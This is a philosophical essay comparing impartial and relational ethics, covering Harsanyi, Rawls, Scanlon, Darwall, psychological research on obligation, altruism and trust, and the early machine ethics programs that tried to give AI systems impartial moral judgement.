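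An impartialist can easily answer that one child will exist either way, and it is better if that child can see. The question is harder when the choice also affects how many people will exist. Suppose one policy leads to ten million people with a welfare of 8 each and another to twenty million people with a welfare of 5 each. The second policy has the higher total (100 million against 80 million) and the first has the higher average. Impartialists disagree about which matters. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) point out in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that someone who wants the best overall outcome may have to approve of creating a much larger and much worse-off population.

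One relational reply attaches claims to types of people or to standpoints, which anyone might come to occupy. Katz explains this with a drunk driver, Abraham, who swerves along an otherwise empty road at night and passes Bill without hitting him. We can see why Abraham acted wrongly by comparing what drivers lose if they may not drive drunk with what other people on the road risk if drivers may, without knowing anything about Bill. The risk of death is much worse than the inconvenience of finding another way home. We can compare the standpoints of "parents" and "future children" in the same way. Taking pills for two months is a small burden compared with blindness, so Wilma acted wrongly, whichever child she had.

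Katz accepts this conclusion but denies that Wilma wronged Pebbles. If Bill had stayed at home that night, Abraham would still have acted wrongly, but it would be odd to say that he wronged Bill or anybody else. Katz thinks Wilma's case is similar. If she tells Pebbles, "You wouldn't be here otherwise," Pebbles could reasonably accept this as a justification, because the blindness takes away much less than her life is worth to her.

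So if claims attach to standpoints, people can act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. Darwall can accept this, because he thinks any member of the moral community may blame Wilma. It is much harder for Wallace to accept, because he holds that moral obligations in general are owed to someone.

To avoid this drawback, Hurley and Weinberg argue that you can wrong people without making them worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to let a man board because of his race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on it. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. Parfit thought that people like Pebbles would consent in retrospect to what was done, and so give up their complaint. Hurley and Weinberg reply that if Pebbles is glad to be alive, this shows only that she is better off existing, and her mother may still have wronged her.

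The airline example is convincing, but it differs from Wilma's case. The airline could have respected the man's claim by letting him board, but if Wilma had taken her pills, there would have been no Pebbles whose claim she could respect. Hurley and Weinberg could answer that we can wrong people by creating claims that we know we won't meet, as when someone makes a promise he can't keep. This answer works better for the nuclear waste, because by the time it leaks, its victims exist and have the same claim as anyone else not to be poisoned. It is less clear that Pebbles has a claim to sight that her mother could have met.

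Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, says that accepting the argument's implausible conclusion is more satisfactory than rejecting any of its five plausible premises. We would then have to say that Wilma did nothing wrong, and few people will want to say the same about the nuclear waste.

### Three people and two policies

A standpoint that anyone might occupy is close to an idea that the economist John Harsanyi used to defend utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, considers a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is doing so well out of it. This is a reasonable preference, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose between the two systems on the assumption that he had an equal chance of ending up in any position in either. A rational person in that situation chooses the system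 with the highest expected utility. If there are *n* positions, and *U*₁ to *U*ₙ measure how good each would be for the person in it, the expected utility is

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ) / *n*

This is the average utility of everyone in the society, so Harsanyi's observer is a utilitarian who maximises the average. With a fixed population, this is the same as maximising the total.

Suppose that three people live under one of two policies:

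| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss if we choose A | 0 | 0 | 5 | |
| Loss if we choose B | 4 | 4 | 0 | |

The observer chooses A, because 6 is more than 5. A relational theorist who compares complaints one by one looks at the last two rows instead. The largest loss anyone suffers is 5 if we choose A and 4 if we choose B, so she chooses B. She doesn't add the two losses of 4, because nobody suffers a loss of 8.

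If the numbers were sums of money, a cautious observer might well also choose B, to avoid the one-in-three chance of getting nothing. But Harsanyi's utilities already take account of people's attitudes to risk. He describes a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but his willingness to buy the ticket shows that winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5. An observer who treated a utility of 9 as less than 9 because he disliked gambling would be counting his caution twice.

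John Rawls used a similar device, the *veil of ignorance*, but thought that people behind it should make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called **maximin**. Maximin also favours B, but for a different reason. If Policy A gave person 3 a 4 instead of a 0, maximin would still favour B, because 4 is less than 5. The strongest complaint would favour A, since person 3 would lose only 1 under A and the other two would each lose 4 under B. Harsanyi thinks maximin is highly irrational. *Separateness of persons*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism that Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, notes that maximin would require us to give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth before averting a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed.

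Comparing complaints avoids that result but ignores how many people have each complaint. If two million people would get 9 under Policy A and one person would get 0, that one person would still have the strongest complaint, which would favour giving everybody 5. Ignoring numbers seems right in some cases. In one of Scanlon's examples, an accident in a television transmitter room has left Jones in severe pain, and we can spare him an hour of it only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. Most people would help Jones however many are watching.

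Parfit suggested instead that we should help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers, and benefits to worse-off people matter more. To choose between the explanations, he considered small benefits to people who are badly off. In his example, we could give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer, or fifty more years to one adult. The adult has the most to lose, but surely we should help the children. A defender of complaints can reply that a dying child's complaint is stronger than the number of years suggests. But then she has to say how to measure complaints, and comparing 5 with 4 no longer settles much.

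Parfit also showed that comparing single complaints can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that a community has just over a million members, and that we choose repeatedly between giving one of them an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. If we compare individual losses, we always choose the year, because no one else loses more than a minute. Once each member has had a turn, everyone has gained a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained just over a million minutes, or about two years.

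The relational theorist can avoid this by comparing the two series of choices as wholes, since each person could then complain about losing a year. She may still favour the year if we choose only once. *Separateness of persons* argues that she shouldn't, because a minute for everyone is worth just as much the first time as the millionth. But this argument assumes that we can add up the value of minutes in different people's lives, which she denies.

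### Whose point of view does Harsanyi's observer take?

Harsanyi regards his observer as a modern version of Adam Smith's impartial spectator. But Smith's spectator judges how other people behave, while Harsanyi's observer is trying to get a good life for himself. He has to disregard who he is before he can judge, unlike Perry's shopper, who had to realise who he was before he would act. Once he has disregarded who he is, he reasons much as an egoist would. So it isn't obvious that his standpoint is a third-person one, even though it gives everyone's interests the same weight.

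Harsanyi can reply that self-interest is only a device. The observer might be an outsider who won't live in the society, and nobody has to be ignorant of his own position, as long as he tries to disregard it. The observer must also consider each position from the point of view of the person who occupies it. If I hate seafood, I mustn't judge how much a fish lover enjoys her dinner by imagining myself eating it.

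Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds two ideas of impartiality in Harsanyi's argument: not knowing who you are and treating everyone equally. Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance and then from ignorance to equal chances, and Mongin thinks neither step is compelling. Having no idea which position you will occupy doesn't mean you should regard them all as equally likely. Mongin also asks how the observer compares being me, with my tastes, to being you, with yours. Two observers might compare us differently, and Harsanyi hasn't shown why they must agree. Each observer may then end up with his own formula for what is best, which is a problem for anyone who hoped the observer would have no point of view of his own.

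Scanlon objects to an earlier step. He accepts that if everyone has good reason to agree to a principle, then I would have reason to agree to it whoever I turned out to be. But this is different from Harsanyi's question of what a self-interested person would choose if he might turn out to be anyone. A gambler might choose Policy A for its two-in-three chance of a 9. But Person 3 never had that chance and gets nothing, so telling him that he would have taken the bet is a poor answer.

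Harsanyi's second argument doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. It assumes that each person's preferences are rational in the sense that decision theory requires, and that the judge's moral preferences are rational in the same sense. It also assumes that the judge prefers any policy that someone prefers and nobody opposes. Harsanyi proved that the judge must then rank policies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If the judge treats everyone alike, the weights are equal, and Policy A wins by 18 to 15. The judge does seem to take a third-person standpoint here, but equal treatment is now an assumption, so the argument can't persuade someone who doubts that she should treat strangers like herself.

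Neither argument gives person 3 a reason to act on the result. Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences, which guide our everyday behaviour, from moral preferences, which guide our thinking in the possibly very rare moments when we force ourselves to be impartial. He allows that moral preferences may have little influence on what people do. So person 3 can agree that A is morally better and still want B, as Sidgwick's egoist might.

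### The separateness of persons

Going to the dentist is sensible because a little pain today saves you from more pain next year. Rawls thought that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person making choices like this, and he complained that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". But under Policy A, person 3 loses 5 and other people get the benefit. Robert Nozick made the same complaint about using one person for the sake of others, since that person has only one life and gets nothing in return.

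Utilitarians reply that the people who benefit are also separate persons with only one life each. If it were always wrong to make someone worse off without compensating him, we couldn't tax the rich to help the poor, which Rawls's own theory often requires. This seems enough to answer Nozick's version. Person 3 can't have a right to veto every policy that is bad for him, because persons 1 and 2 could then veto Policy B.

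A subtler version is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers for welfare. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, thinks the strongest form of the objection is that they treat individuals' interests as interchangeable means to the total good. He imagines Connie, who has two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. She sees that the total will be the same whichever she saves, so she doesn't care which, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks a utilitarian can agree that something is badly wrong with Connie, because your happiness and mine can be two distinct goods even though they are equally important. A better utilitarian would feel torn, and would regret the death of the person she couldn't save.

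Seth Lazar doubts that anyone ever held Connie's view. In a passage quoted in *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018), he says that total well-being just *is* the well-being of all the individuals taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake and individuals only as a means to it. Hooker makes a similar point against Cottingham. If Lazar and Hooker are right, the charge that utilitarians care about a total instead of people had little force even before Chappell answered it.

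In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell has since claimed that the objection applies better to the other side. He argues that only those who think it is five times worse for five people to die under torture than for one, other things being equal, fully respect the separateness of persons. He reasons that if each person matters separately, each additional victim should make things worse by as much as the first did. By contrast, Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks that consequentialists can answer the usual interpretations too easily, because these attack parts of the theory that consequentialists can change.

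Fischer's suspicion seems justified. Chappell's utilitarian cares about person 3 for his own sake and regrets choosing Policy A, but she still chooses it, and person 3 might reasonably want more than regret. In an essay on equality, Nagel suggested looking at each result from each person's point of view and choosing the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. On that test, person 3's loss is compared with what each of the others stands to lose, one person at a time, so the two gains of 4 don't combine to outweigh it. Separateness then affects the decision as well as how we feel about it. But this test relies on the same comparison of complaints that raised a problem in the case of the million children.

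### How much can strangers ask?

Many people have the opposite worry, that impartial ethics gives too much weight to strangers. Hooker imagines always raising money for the very poor instead of spending an evening with his friends. He might do far more good each time, but before long he would have no friends. According to the **demandingness objection**, a morality that requires so much of us can't be correct.

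An impartialist can ask why people who object that morality demands too much count only the giver's burden. If he may keep his money, a stranger may have to go without food, which she would also find very demanding. The objectors seem to assume that requiring him to give is worse than leaving her hungry. Relational theorists can defend this assumption because they distinguish what happens to people from what others may require of them. A famine is terrible for the stranger, but nobody is requiring her to starve, whereas a duty to give would require the giver to part with his money.

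Philip Pettit, a consequentialist, draws a similar line between what it is best for you to do and what people can reasonably denounce you for not doing. You have no excuse for walking past a child whom only you can save, but if millions of people could help, having done your fair share is a good excuse, even if a child dies because others didn't do theirs. This makes the demands on you much smaller. But your excuse doesn't help the child who dies, and if you can see that nobody else will help, it is hard to see why you should stop at your share.

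It isn't clear that relational ethics requires less of us than impartial ethics. Scanlon describes feeling crushed by Singer's article on famine. He thought about how much good he could do, but also had what seemed a separate thought, that it would be *wrong* not to help when he could do so this easily. He thinks our desire to justify ourselves to other people explains the second thought better than sympathy does. If so, people we will never meet can have a claim to our help, as Singer supposed.

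Relational theories may also require nearly as much of us as impartial ones. A hungry stranger's complaint is much stronger than your complaint about the cost of one more donation, and the same is true for each stranger after her. A relational theorist can limit these demands by counting everything you have already given. But the last stranger is as hungry as the first, and the theorist has to tell her that you have done enough for other people. An impartialist who follows Hooker's rules or accepts Parfit's partial reasons will have to tell her much the same thing.

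## What psychology shows about impartial and relational motives

A few people give a kidney to someone they have never met, which is more than almost any moral theory requires. These donors provide better evidence than a thought experiment does about whether a stranger's need can motivate anyone without help from affection, loyalty or self-interest.

We learn much less from psychological experiments about normative reasons than about motives, unless we add the internalist's premise that reasons depend on motives. Even then, Williams and Michael Smith were concerned with people who deliberate soundly or under ideal conditions, and experimenters can't create those conditions. Experiments can refute the claim that impartial considerations never move anyone, but they can't show that such considerations would move everyone who thought clearly.

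Darwall analyses the concept of obligation. In *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) turn his account into the psychological hypothesis that moral norms motivate us because of our relations with people who make claims on us. That hypothesis could be false even if Darwall is right about the concept. For example, people might keep their promises mostly out of habit and still be answerable to one another for keeping them.

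### From partners to groups

Tomasello (2020), a psychologist who studies children and great apes, builds a theory along these lines in *The moral psychology of obligation*. He takes much of his vocabulary from Darwall, but thinks Darwall leaves open why people care at all when others blame them.

Some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, but they don't rebuke a partner who hunts badly or feel bound to share the meat fairly. Tomasello thinks that at some point our ancestors could no longer get enough food alone. Everyone then needed good partners and had to be one to attract them. People also began to protest when a partner let them down, which gave the partner a chance to improve before being replaced. In his view, Hume was mainly describing how we choose partners, by judging who has the virtues of a good one, while Darwall describes how we try to improve the partners we have.

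When two people commit themselves to a joint task, each accepts that the other may object on behalf of both of them. As groups grew, people came to treat their whole culture as a large joint task, with norms that any member could enforce on any other. Commitments between partners correspond roughly to Darwall's directed duties, and group norms to obligations that we owe to nobody in particular. Children seem to develop the first by about age three and the second between three and five.

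In one experiment, a three-year-old agrees to an adult's suggestion that they play a game together, and the experimenters then tempt the child away with a more enjoyable game. Most of the children acknowledge that they are breaking off the first game by asking permission, apologising, announcing that they are going or looking anxiously at the adult before they leave. According to Tomasello, they do none of this if they and the adult were playing without an agreement. A review, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reports more cautiously that three- and four-year-olds were more likely to acknowledge leaving if there was an agreement. It also describes an experiment in which the adult stopped playing. Three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, tried more often to bring the adult back if the adult had explicitly invited them to play together.

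Three-year-olds also protest when a partner doesn't do his part in a task they have both agreed to, though not if the partner doesn't know what to do. In a third experiment, two three-year-olds work together to pull in some rewards, and by luck one gets more than the other. The unlucky child often remarks on it, and the lucky child hands over the extra about three-quarters of the time. Children who haven't worked together almost never share the extra. In a similar experiment, chimpanzees let a partner take rewards equally often whether or not they had worked together.

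Children who had worked together gave their partner only enough to make the shares equal. Tomasello argues that they would have been more generous if they were sharing just because working together had made them fonder of each other. Five-year-olds were also content with a smaller share if everyone had agreed beforehand to decide the shares by rolling a die. A child whose partner lets her down tends to say something like "One must pull on the rope", rather than that she doesn't like what he is doing.

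This seems a good answer for sharing and protest. The behaviour of the children who left the game is easier to explain in other ways, since adults teach children to say when they are leaving, and an adult had proposed the game. The experiments also don't favour Darwall over his relational rivals. The review points out that what "we" are committed to do is often indistinguishable from what we have agreed, or would agree, to do, which seems closer to Scanlon's view.

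An impartialist might also find support in the remark about the rope, because it contains no "you" or "I". Tomasello says that the standards apply to anyone who takes that role, and cites Nagel for the idea that the child sees herself and her partner as equivalent. The partnership is therefore impartial from the start, but only in the sense that two people apply a rule to each other in the same way. A child can accept such a rule without caring about anyone outside the game.

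### Where the group ends

Children in the second step also seem to see obligation as limited to members of a group. In a study by Rhodes that Tomasello cites, three- and four-year-olds heard about two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. They expected flurps not to harm other flurps, and thought it less bad for a flurp to harm a zaz than to harm another flurp. Yet they didn't expect flurps to help each other more than they helped zazes. Tomasello infers that children connect obligation with group membership, and that this is more than a warmer feeling towards members.

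In a commentary on Tomasello's article, Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro argue that he doesn't distinguish enough between duties to help and duties not to harm. Adults tend to see duties not to harm as mandatory and duties to help as more discretionary. If children do too, we can't use the study of flurps and zazes to draw conclusions about both. A child might well think that nobody has to help a zaz without thinking that a drowning zaz has no claim on anyone.

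Tomasello doubts that we have obligations to invading Martians, as opposed to sympathy for them. He also asks whether we would owe an animal an apology for failing to cooperate with it. A shared "we" could be the common order that Thompson was looking for, but it leaves out everyone who isn't yet part of it. Tomasello allows, though, that some people come to include far more beings in their moral community as they grow up.

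His theory can't show whether they are right or wrong to do so, because he counts an attitude as a sense of obligation only if it goes with things like protest, apology and guilt within some "we". Concern for outsiders then comes out as sympathy almost by definition. *Questioning origins* makes a related criticism of theories that trace morality to emotions. Each theorist has to decide which emotions are the moral ones, and this decision already contains ethical assumptions. Singer would say that we are obliged to wade into the pond to save a child we don't know, whatever group the child belongs to, and the experiments on flurps are not evidence against that claim.

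The evidence is also limited because nearly all the detailed data on how children develop come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Tomasello says that until this changes, nobody can regard his account as true of all humans.

### Kidneys for strangers

If obligation grows out of partnership, we need another explanation for why some people make great sacrifices for strangers. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) compared 347 people who had made a rare and substantial sacrifice for others with 207 people who hadn't. Of the 347, 132 had given a kidney to an anonymous stranger. The rest had given a kidney to a particular person, donated bone marrow or part of their liver, risked their lives in a rescue, or worked for organisations such as Doctors Without Borders.

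Some of them also took a test of *social discounting*, which measures how quickly generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant. You imagine a list of the hundred people closest to you. Number 1 is your closest friend or relative, and number 100 is someone whose name you may not even know. You then choose repeatedly between keeping a sum of money and giving it up for the person at a certain place on the list. For most people the results fit this curve:

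*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the person's place on the list, *v* is how much you would give up for them, *V*₀ is the amount before any discount for distance, and *k* is how fast your generosity falls. Suppose *V*₀ is $80. With a *k* of 0.06, you would give up about $75 for your closest friend and $11 for person 100. Lowering *k* to 0.015 raises the amount for your friend only slightly, to about $79, but nearly triples the amount for person 100, to $32.

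A quarter is roughly what Rhoads and colleagues found for people who gave a kidney to a stranger, compared with the controls. (They report a difference of 1.33 in the logarithm of *k*, which I take to be a natural logarithm; the margin of error runs from about a tenth to two-thirds.)

Liver donors, aid workers and people who had given a kidney to someone in particular also discounted less than the controls. Rescuers and marrow donors showed no clear difference, though only 27 rescuers took part.

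The donors' generosity still falls with distance, so they are less partial than other people rather than impartial. Only 58 controls took the discounting test. The donors took it after donating, so giving away a kidney may have changed how they think about strangers. But it would be hard to explain the donors as people seeking relief from their own discomfort, because both groups scored lower than the controls on a measure of how distressed people feel for themselves in an emergency.

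Kidney donations are also hard to explain by accountability, since few people would blame anyone for keeping both kidneys. Darwall can accept that some people make large sacrifices that nobody may demand, because his thesis is only about what we owe.

This evidence doesn't establish Sidgwick's or Nagel's view, though. A Humean will say that the donors happen to care about strangers and that this desire moves them. Nagel's view requires that they respond to a reason the rest of us also have but mostly neglect. We can't tell these explanations apart by measuring *k*, because a donor would make the same choices either way.

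### One victim or many

Many people believe that a single child with a name and a photograph moves us more than any number of anonymous victims. Psychologists call this the **identifiable victim effect**. If the effect is real, it would fit the view, held by followers of Buber and Levinas, that ethics begins when we meet a particular person. It would also count against the hope that we naturally respond to the size of a need.

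*Compassion Fade* describes an experiment in which Kogut and Ritov asked people to help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same target sum. People tended to report more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that we give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. Those people gave less to the identified victim but no more to statistical ones, so reflection made them less generous.

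These results have not held up well. Gilad Feldman, in a signed peer review, cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, who combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. They found an average correlation of 0.05, which would account for about 0.25% of the variation in how people respond. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and put the correlation at 0.002. They also repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication, with an estimated effect of 0.000.

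*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, it found no difference between what people would contribute to one identified victim and to one unidentified victim.

Feldman is a co-author of both failed replications, so they are not fully independent of each other or of his review. But other researchers have also had trouble finding the effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying the victim made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*,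 found that participants gave more to identified victims, but only when the experimenters had put the participants in a bad mood. The effect may exist in some conditions, but it is too weak and unreliable to support a theory of ethics.

This gives impartialists less support than they might hope for. If people give as much to one sick child as to eight, they are hardly giving each of the eight equal weight, even though they aren't favouring the one.

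### Whom people trust

Psychologists long studied utilitarian attitudes mainly by asking whether people would kill one person to save several. But utilitarians also hold that a stranger's welfare matters as much as their own mother's, and someone can accept either idea without the other. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures the two separately. Its **instrumental harm** items cover, for example, whether you may hurt an innocent person if that is the only way to help several others. Its **impartial beneficence** items cover sacrifices such as giving up your own leg to save someone's life.

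Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, used this distinction to find out what people think of those who judge like utilitarians. In their largest study, 953 participants each read about a partner who had given an opinion on a dilemma. Some dilemmas were about harm, such as whether to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. Others were about partiality, such as whether a woman should give $500 to her grandson for car repairs or to a charity that vaccinates children against polio. The participants then decided how much of 30 cents to send to the partner. The experimenters doubled whatever they sent, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all. The participants also rated the partner from 1 to 7. The averages were:

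| | Refuses to kill one | Would kill one to save more | Puts family first | Puts strangers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cents sent | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Loyalty | 5.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| As a friend | 5.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| As a political leader | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Participants trusted a partner less with their money if he would kill one person to save more, but not if he put strangers before family. In all four studies, they thought someone who put strangers first would make a worse friend. They also thought that person would make a better president, but only in the first two studies.

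In the last study, participants also rated people's motives. They thought the person who favoured the charity was considerably more altruistic than the one who favoured the grandson, but they still didn't want her as a friend. Linda might likewise admire Juan's concern for the general good and still want a husband who would put her first. Railton and Hare could accept this finding, since they think people do more good if they are disposed to favour their friends. But it counts against trying to live by equal concern every day, because people who try will find it harder to keep their friends.

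Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, tested this in China with a case similar to Godwin's fire. A firefighter can save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work could save many lives. In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants had 100 tokens and could put some into a common fund that benefited everyone in a group of four. The difference was small. They put in an average of 51 tokens if their partner would save the negotiator and 56 if the partner would save the mother. The difference was larger in a second experiment, where 399 people played a trust game and gave 4.4 out of 10 tokens to the impartial partner and 6.1 to the one who would save the mother. Participants found the impartial partner much less warm but no less competent.

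In this study, unlike the one with the 30 cents, impartial judges lost people's trust with money. A mother's life is far more serious than a grandson's car, and the participants came from a different culture, so we can't be sure what caused the difference.

The other finding, that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person for many, has a mixed record. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists a successful 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets. But in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) ran a larger test in which 930 people each played eight games of trust with partners who had judged variations of one dilemma. The participants' own views mattered much more than the details of the dilemma. Both those who would make the sacrifice and those who would refuse trusted partners who agreed with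 them. In a pilot study about flooding a small town to save a larger one, people overall preferred the utilitarian.

People may also be wrong about whom to trust. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that participants expected people who refused the sacrifice to be more trustworthy with money, but that those who refused were no more trustworthy than others.

Everett and colleagues suggest that these preferences could explain why so many people reject utilitarian conclusions. If our ancestors avoided partners who might sacrifice them for the greater good, people with firm scruples would have found more partners and left more descendants. This fits well with Tomasello's account, and an impartialist may want to use it the way de Lazari-Radek and Singer used evolution against egoism. She might say that we feel bound to our friends only because such feelings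 once made people attractive to work with.

Kahane's reply applies here too, since evolution can explain our belief that pain is bad at least as easily. A simpler difficulty is that someone who takes her obligations seriously makes a good partner whether or not she really has them, so we would expect people to look for such partners in either case.

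## Machines designed to judge impartially

People who try to count a stranger's welfare equally with their mother's have to work against their love for her, and may lose friends over it. A machine has no family to favor or career to protect. If a designer can specify how good each outcome is and program a machine to choose the best one, the machine would seem to take the third-person standpoint without effort. This hope has attracted many people to **machine ethics**, the attempt to build systems whose own choices meet ethical standards.

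### From pleasure to duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did much of the early work. They began with a utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and displeasure, because it is easy to program. For each possible act, the machine considers everyone whom the act would affect. It multiplies how intense each person's pleasure or displeasure would be, on a scale from 2 to −2, by how many days it would last and how probable it is. Then it adds up the results:

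total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose you have a headache, a stranger is in severe pain, and there is one dose of painkiller. If you take it, you will certainly get a day of relief worth 1, so the total is 1. If the stranger takes it, there is a 90% chance of a day of relief worth 2, so the total is 1.8. The machine gives it to the stranger because the formula does not include the fact that the headache is yours.

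The Andersons thought a machine could follow this theory better than people do, because people guess instead of doing the arithmetic, overlook some of their options, and favour themselves and their families. But the theory can also require us to sacrifice one person for the good of many, so the Andersons soon gave it up. They turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who thought that we have several basic duties, any of which may outweigh another in a particular case.

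Hooker and Kim describe one of the Andersons' cases in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. (This is John Hooker, not the Brad Hooker who defends impartially chosen rules.) A machine reminds a patient to take a prescribed medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and she refuses. The machine can notify an overseer or leave her alone. It scores each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting her autonomy. Notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2).

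Ross gave no rule for weighing such duties, so the Andersons had a program learn one. In an early version, a health worker had to decide whether to challenge a patient who refused treatment. The program learned a rule from four of the 18 possible cases, and that rule gave the accepted answer in the other 14. The rule was to challenge the refusal if it wasn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

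The program needed very few examples, but it learned only what some ethicists already thought. The Andersons took the accepted answers from a book by two specialists in medical ethics and assumed that others in the field agreed. Hooker and Kim also doubt that the scores can protect anyone. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against a manager to please its 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's gain scores 1, the manager's autonomy must score more than 10,000 to save her from prison, though with one shareholder a score of 2 would be enough. The Andersons could answer that their rule sets a threshold for each duty instead of adding up the scores. But they would still have to ask ethicists where the threshold should be when thousands of people would gain.

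### Behind the veil with a machine

The Andersons defend their programme in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues. They say that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that designers can leave this bias out of a machine. They also think the work changes how people approach ethics, because someone who designs a machine asks how it should treat us rather than how she can keep or improve her own position. The Andersons compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, where you have to consider that you might be the neediest person in society.

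The comparison is good because the designer of a care robot may one day be its patient, but it doesn't determine what she should program. If she worries most about being the neediest person, she will choose the policy that gives all three people 5, while Harsanyi's observer will choose the one with the higher average. Both ways of choosing are impartial, so someone has to pick one before the machine can calculate what to do.

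Alejandro Rosas, a co-author of the same paper, thinks a machine could have what Kant called a holy will, which does the right thing without ever being tempted to do otherwise. Alan Winfield, another co-author, has built simple robots that face ethical dilemmas, and he calls it a fallacy that robots can resolve them better than people. The Andersons themselves don't want a machine to act on its own in any area where ethicists disagree about what it should do.

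### What a machine maximises

In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) argues that consequentialism suits machines because the two have the same structure. A machine has a goal, and any future machine with general intelligence would plausibly also maximise and be impartial. Consequentialism likewise requires us to bring about the best outcome, judged impartially.

In his example, two driverless cars that can communicate are travelling side by side on a crowded motorway. Car A has five passengers and car B has one. A third car is about to hit A. If A speeds up, brakes or does nothing, its five passengers and an unknown number of other people are in danger. So B drives off the road with its passenger inside, and A escapes into the empty lane.

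Della Foresta then supposes that B's manufacturer has programmed it always to protect its own passenger, because people prefer to buy such cars. B stays in its lane and A can't escape. He takes this to show that all the cars need to share an impartial ethics. But it also shows that we can't infer impartiality from the structure of machines. This version of B can maximise too, by choosing whatever is safest for its passenger. B has no family, but its manufacturer has a reason to favour customers. A chess program likewise maximises its chances of winning without being impartial between the players. Designers can make a machine impartial, but they need a reason to do so, and the fact that machines maximise isn't one.

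The passenger in B might ask what entitles two cars to sacrifice his life to save other people. An impartialist can reply that, before setting out, everyone is safer if all cars cooperate like this. That is a decent reply if he knew about the arrangement when he got in. If he didn't, it shows only that he would have been wise to accept the arrangement if someone had offered it to him.

Another problem is that a consequentialist machine would have to predict a great deal. Della Foresta suggests that it could use shortcuts, such as focusing mostly on its surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. This may be reasonable, since Sidgwick allowed us to give less weight to what is uncertain. But such a machine would detect the child in Singer's pond and miss the refugees on another continent, as most of us do.

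### The observer who knows everything

Philosophers imagined an impartial judge long before anyone tried to build one. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say how any **ideal observer** would react to it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine all of them. He has no personal stake in the matter, no special feelings for anyone involved, and always judges consistently. Firth thought that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

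On this theory, an act is right because the observer approves of it. Critics object that none of us can know how such a being would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict the observer's reactions without sharing his abilities, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to navigate by echoes. Our predictions need only be reliable, and in ordinary cases those of a decent person who knows the facts probably are. We have no reason to think the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on some planet of Alpha Centauri, although it might. Kawall adds that the theory is an account of what rightness is and doesn't require anyone to deliberate like the observer. Asking a perceptive friend might work better. The observer could also approve of people who favour those they love, so a man who saves his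 wife may be acting rightly.

It is harder to explain why the observer's verdict should bind or motivate us, a worry Ben-Moshe raises against Firth in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. Suppose the observer would approve of your giving the painkiller to the stranger. If he would approve *because* she is in pain, then her pain seems to be your reason, and his approval adds nothing to it. If his approval gives you the reason, we need to know why you should care about the reactions of someone so unlike you.

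Ben-Moshe thinks Adam Smith's impartial spectator does better, because he develops out of ordinary life:

1. We judge other people and find them judging us, so we learn to see ourselves through their eyes.
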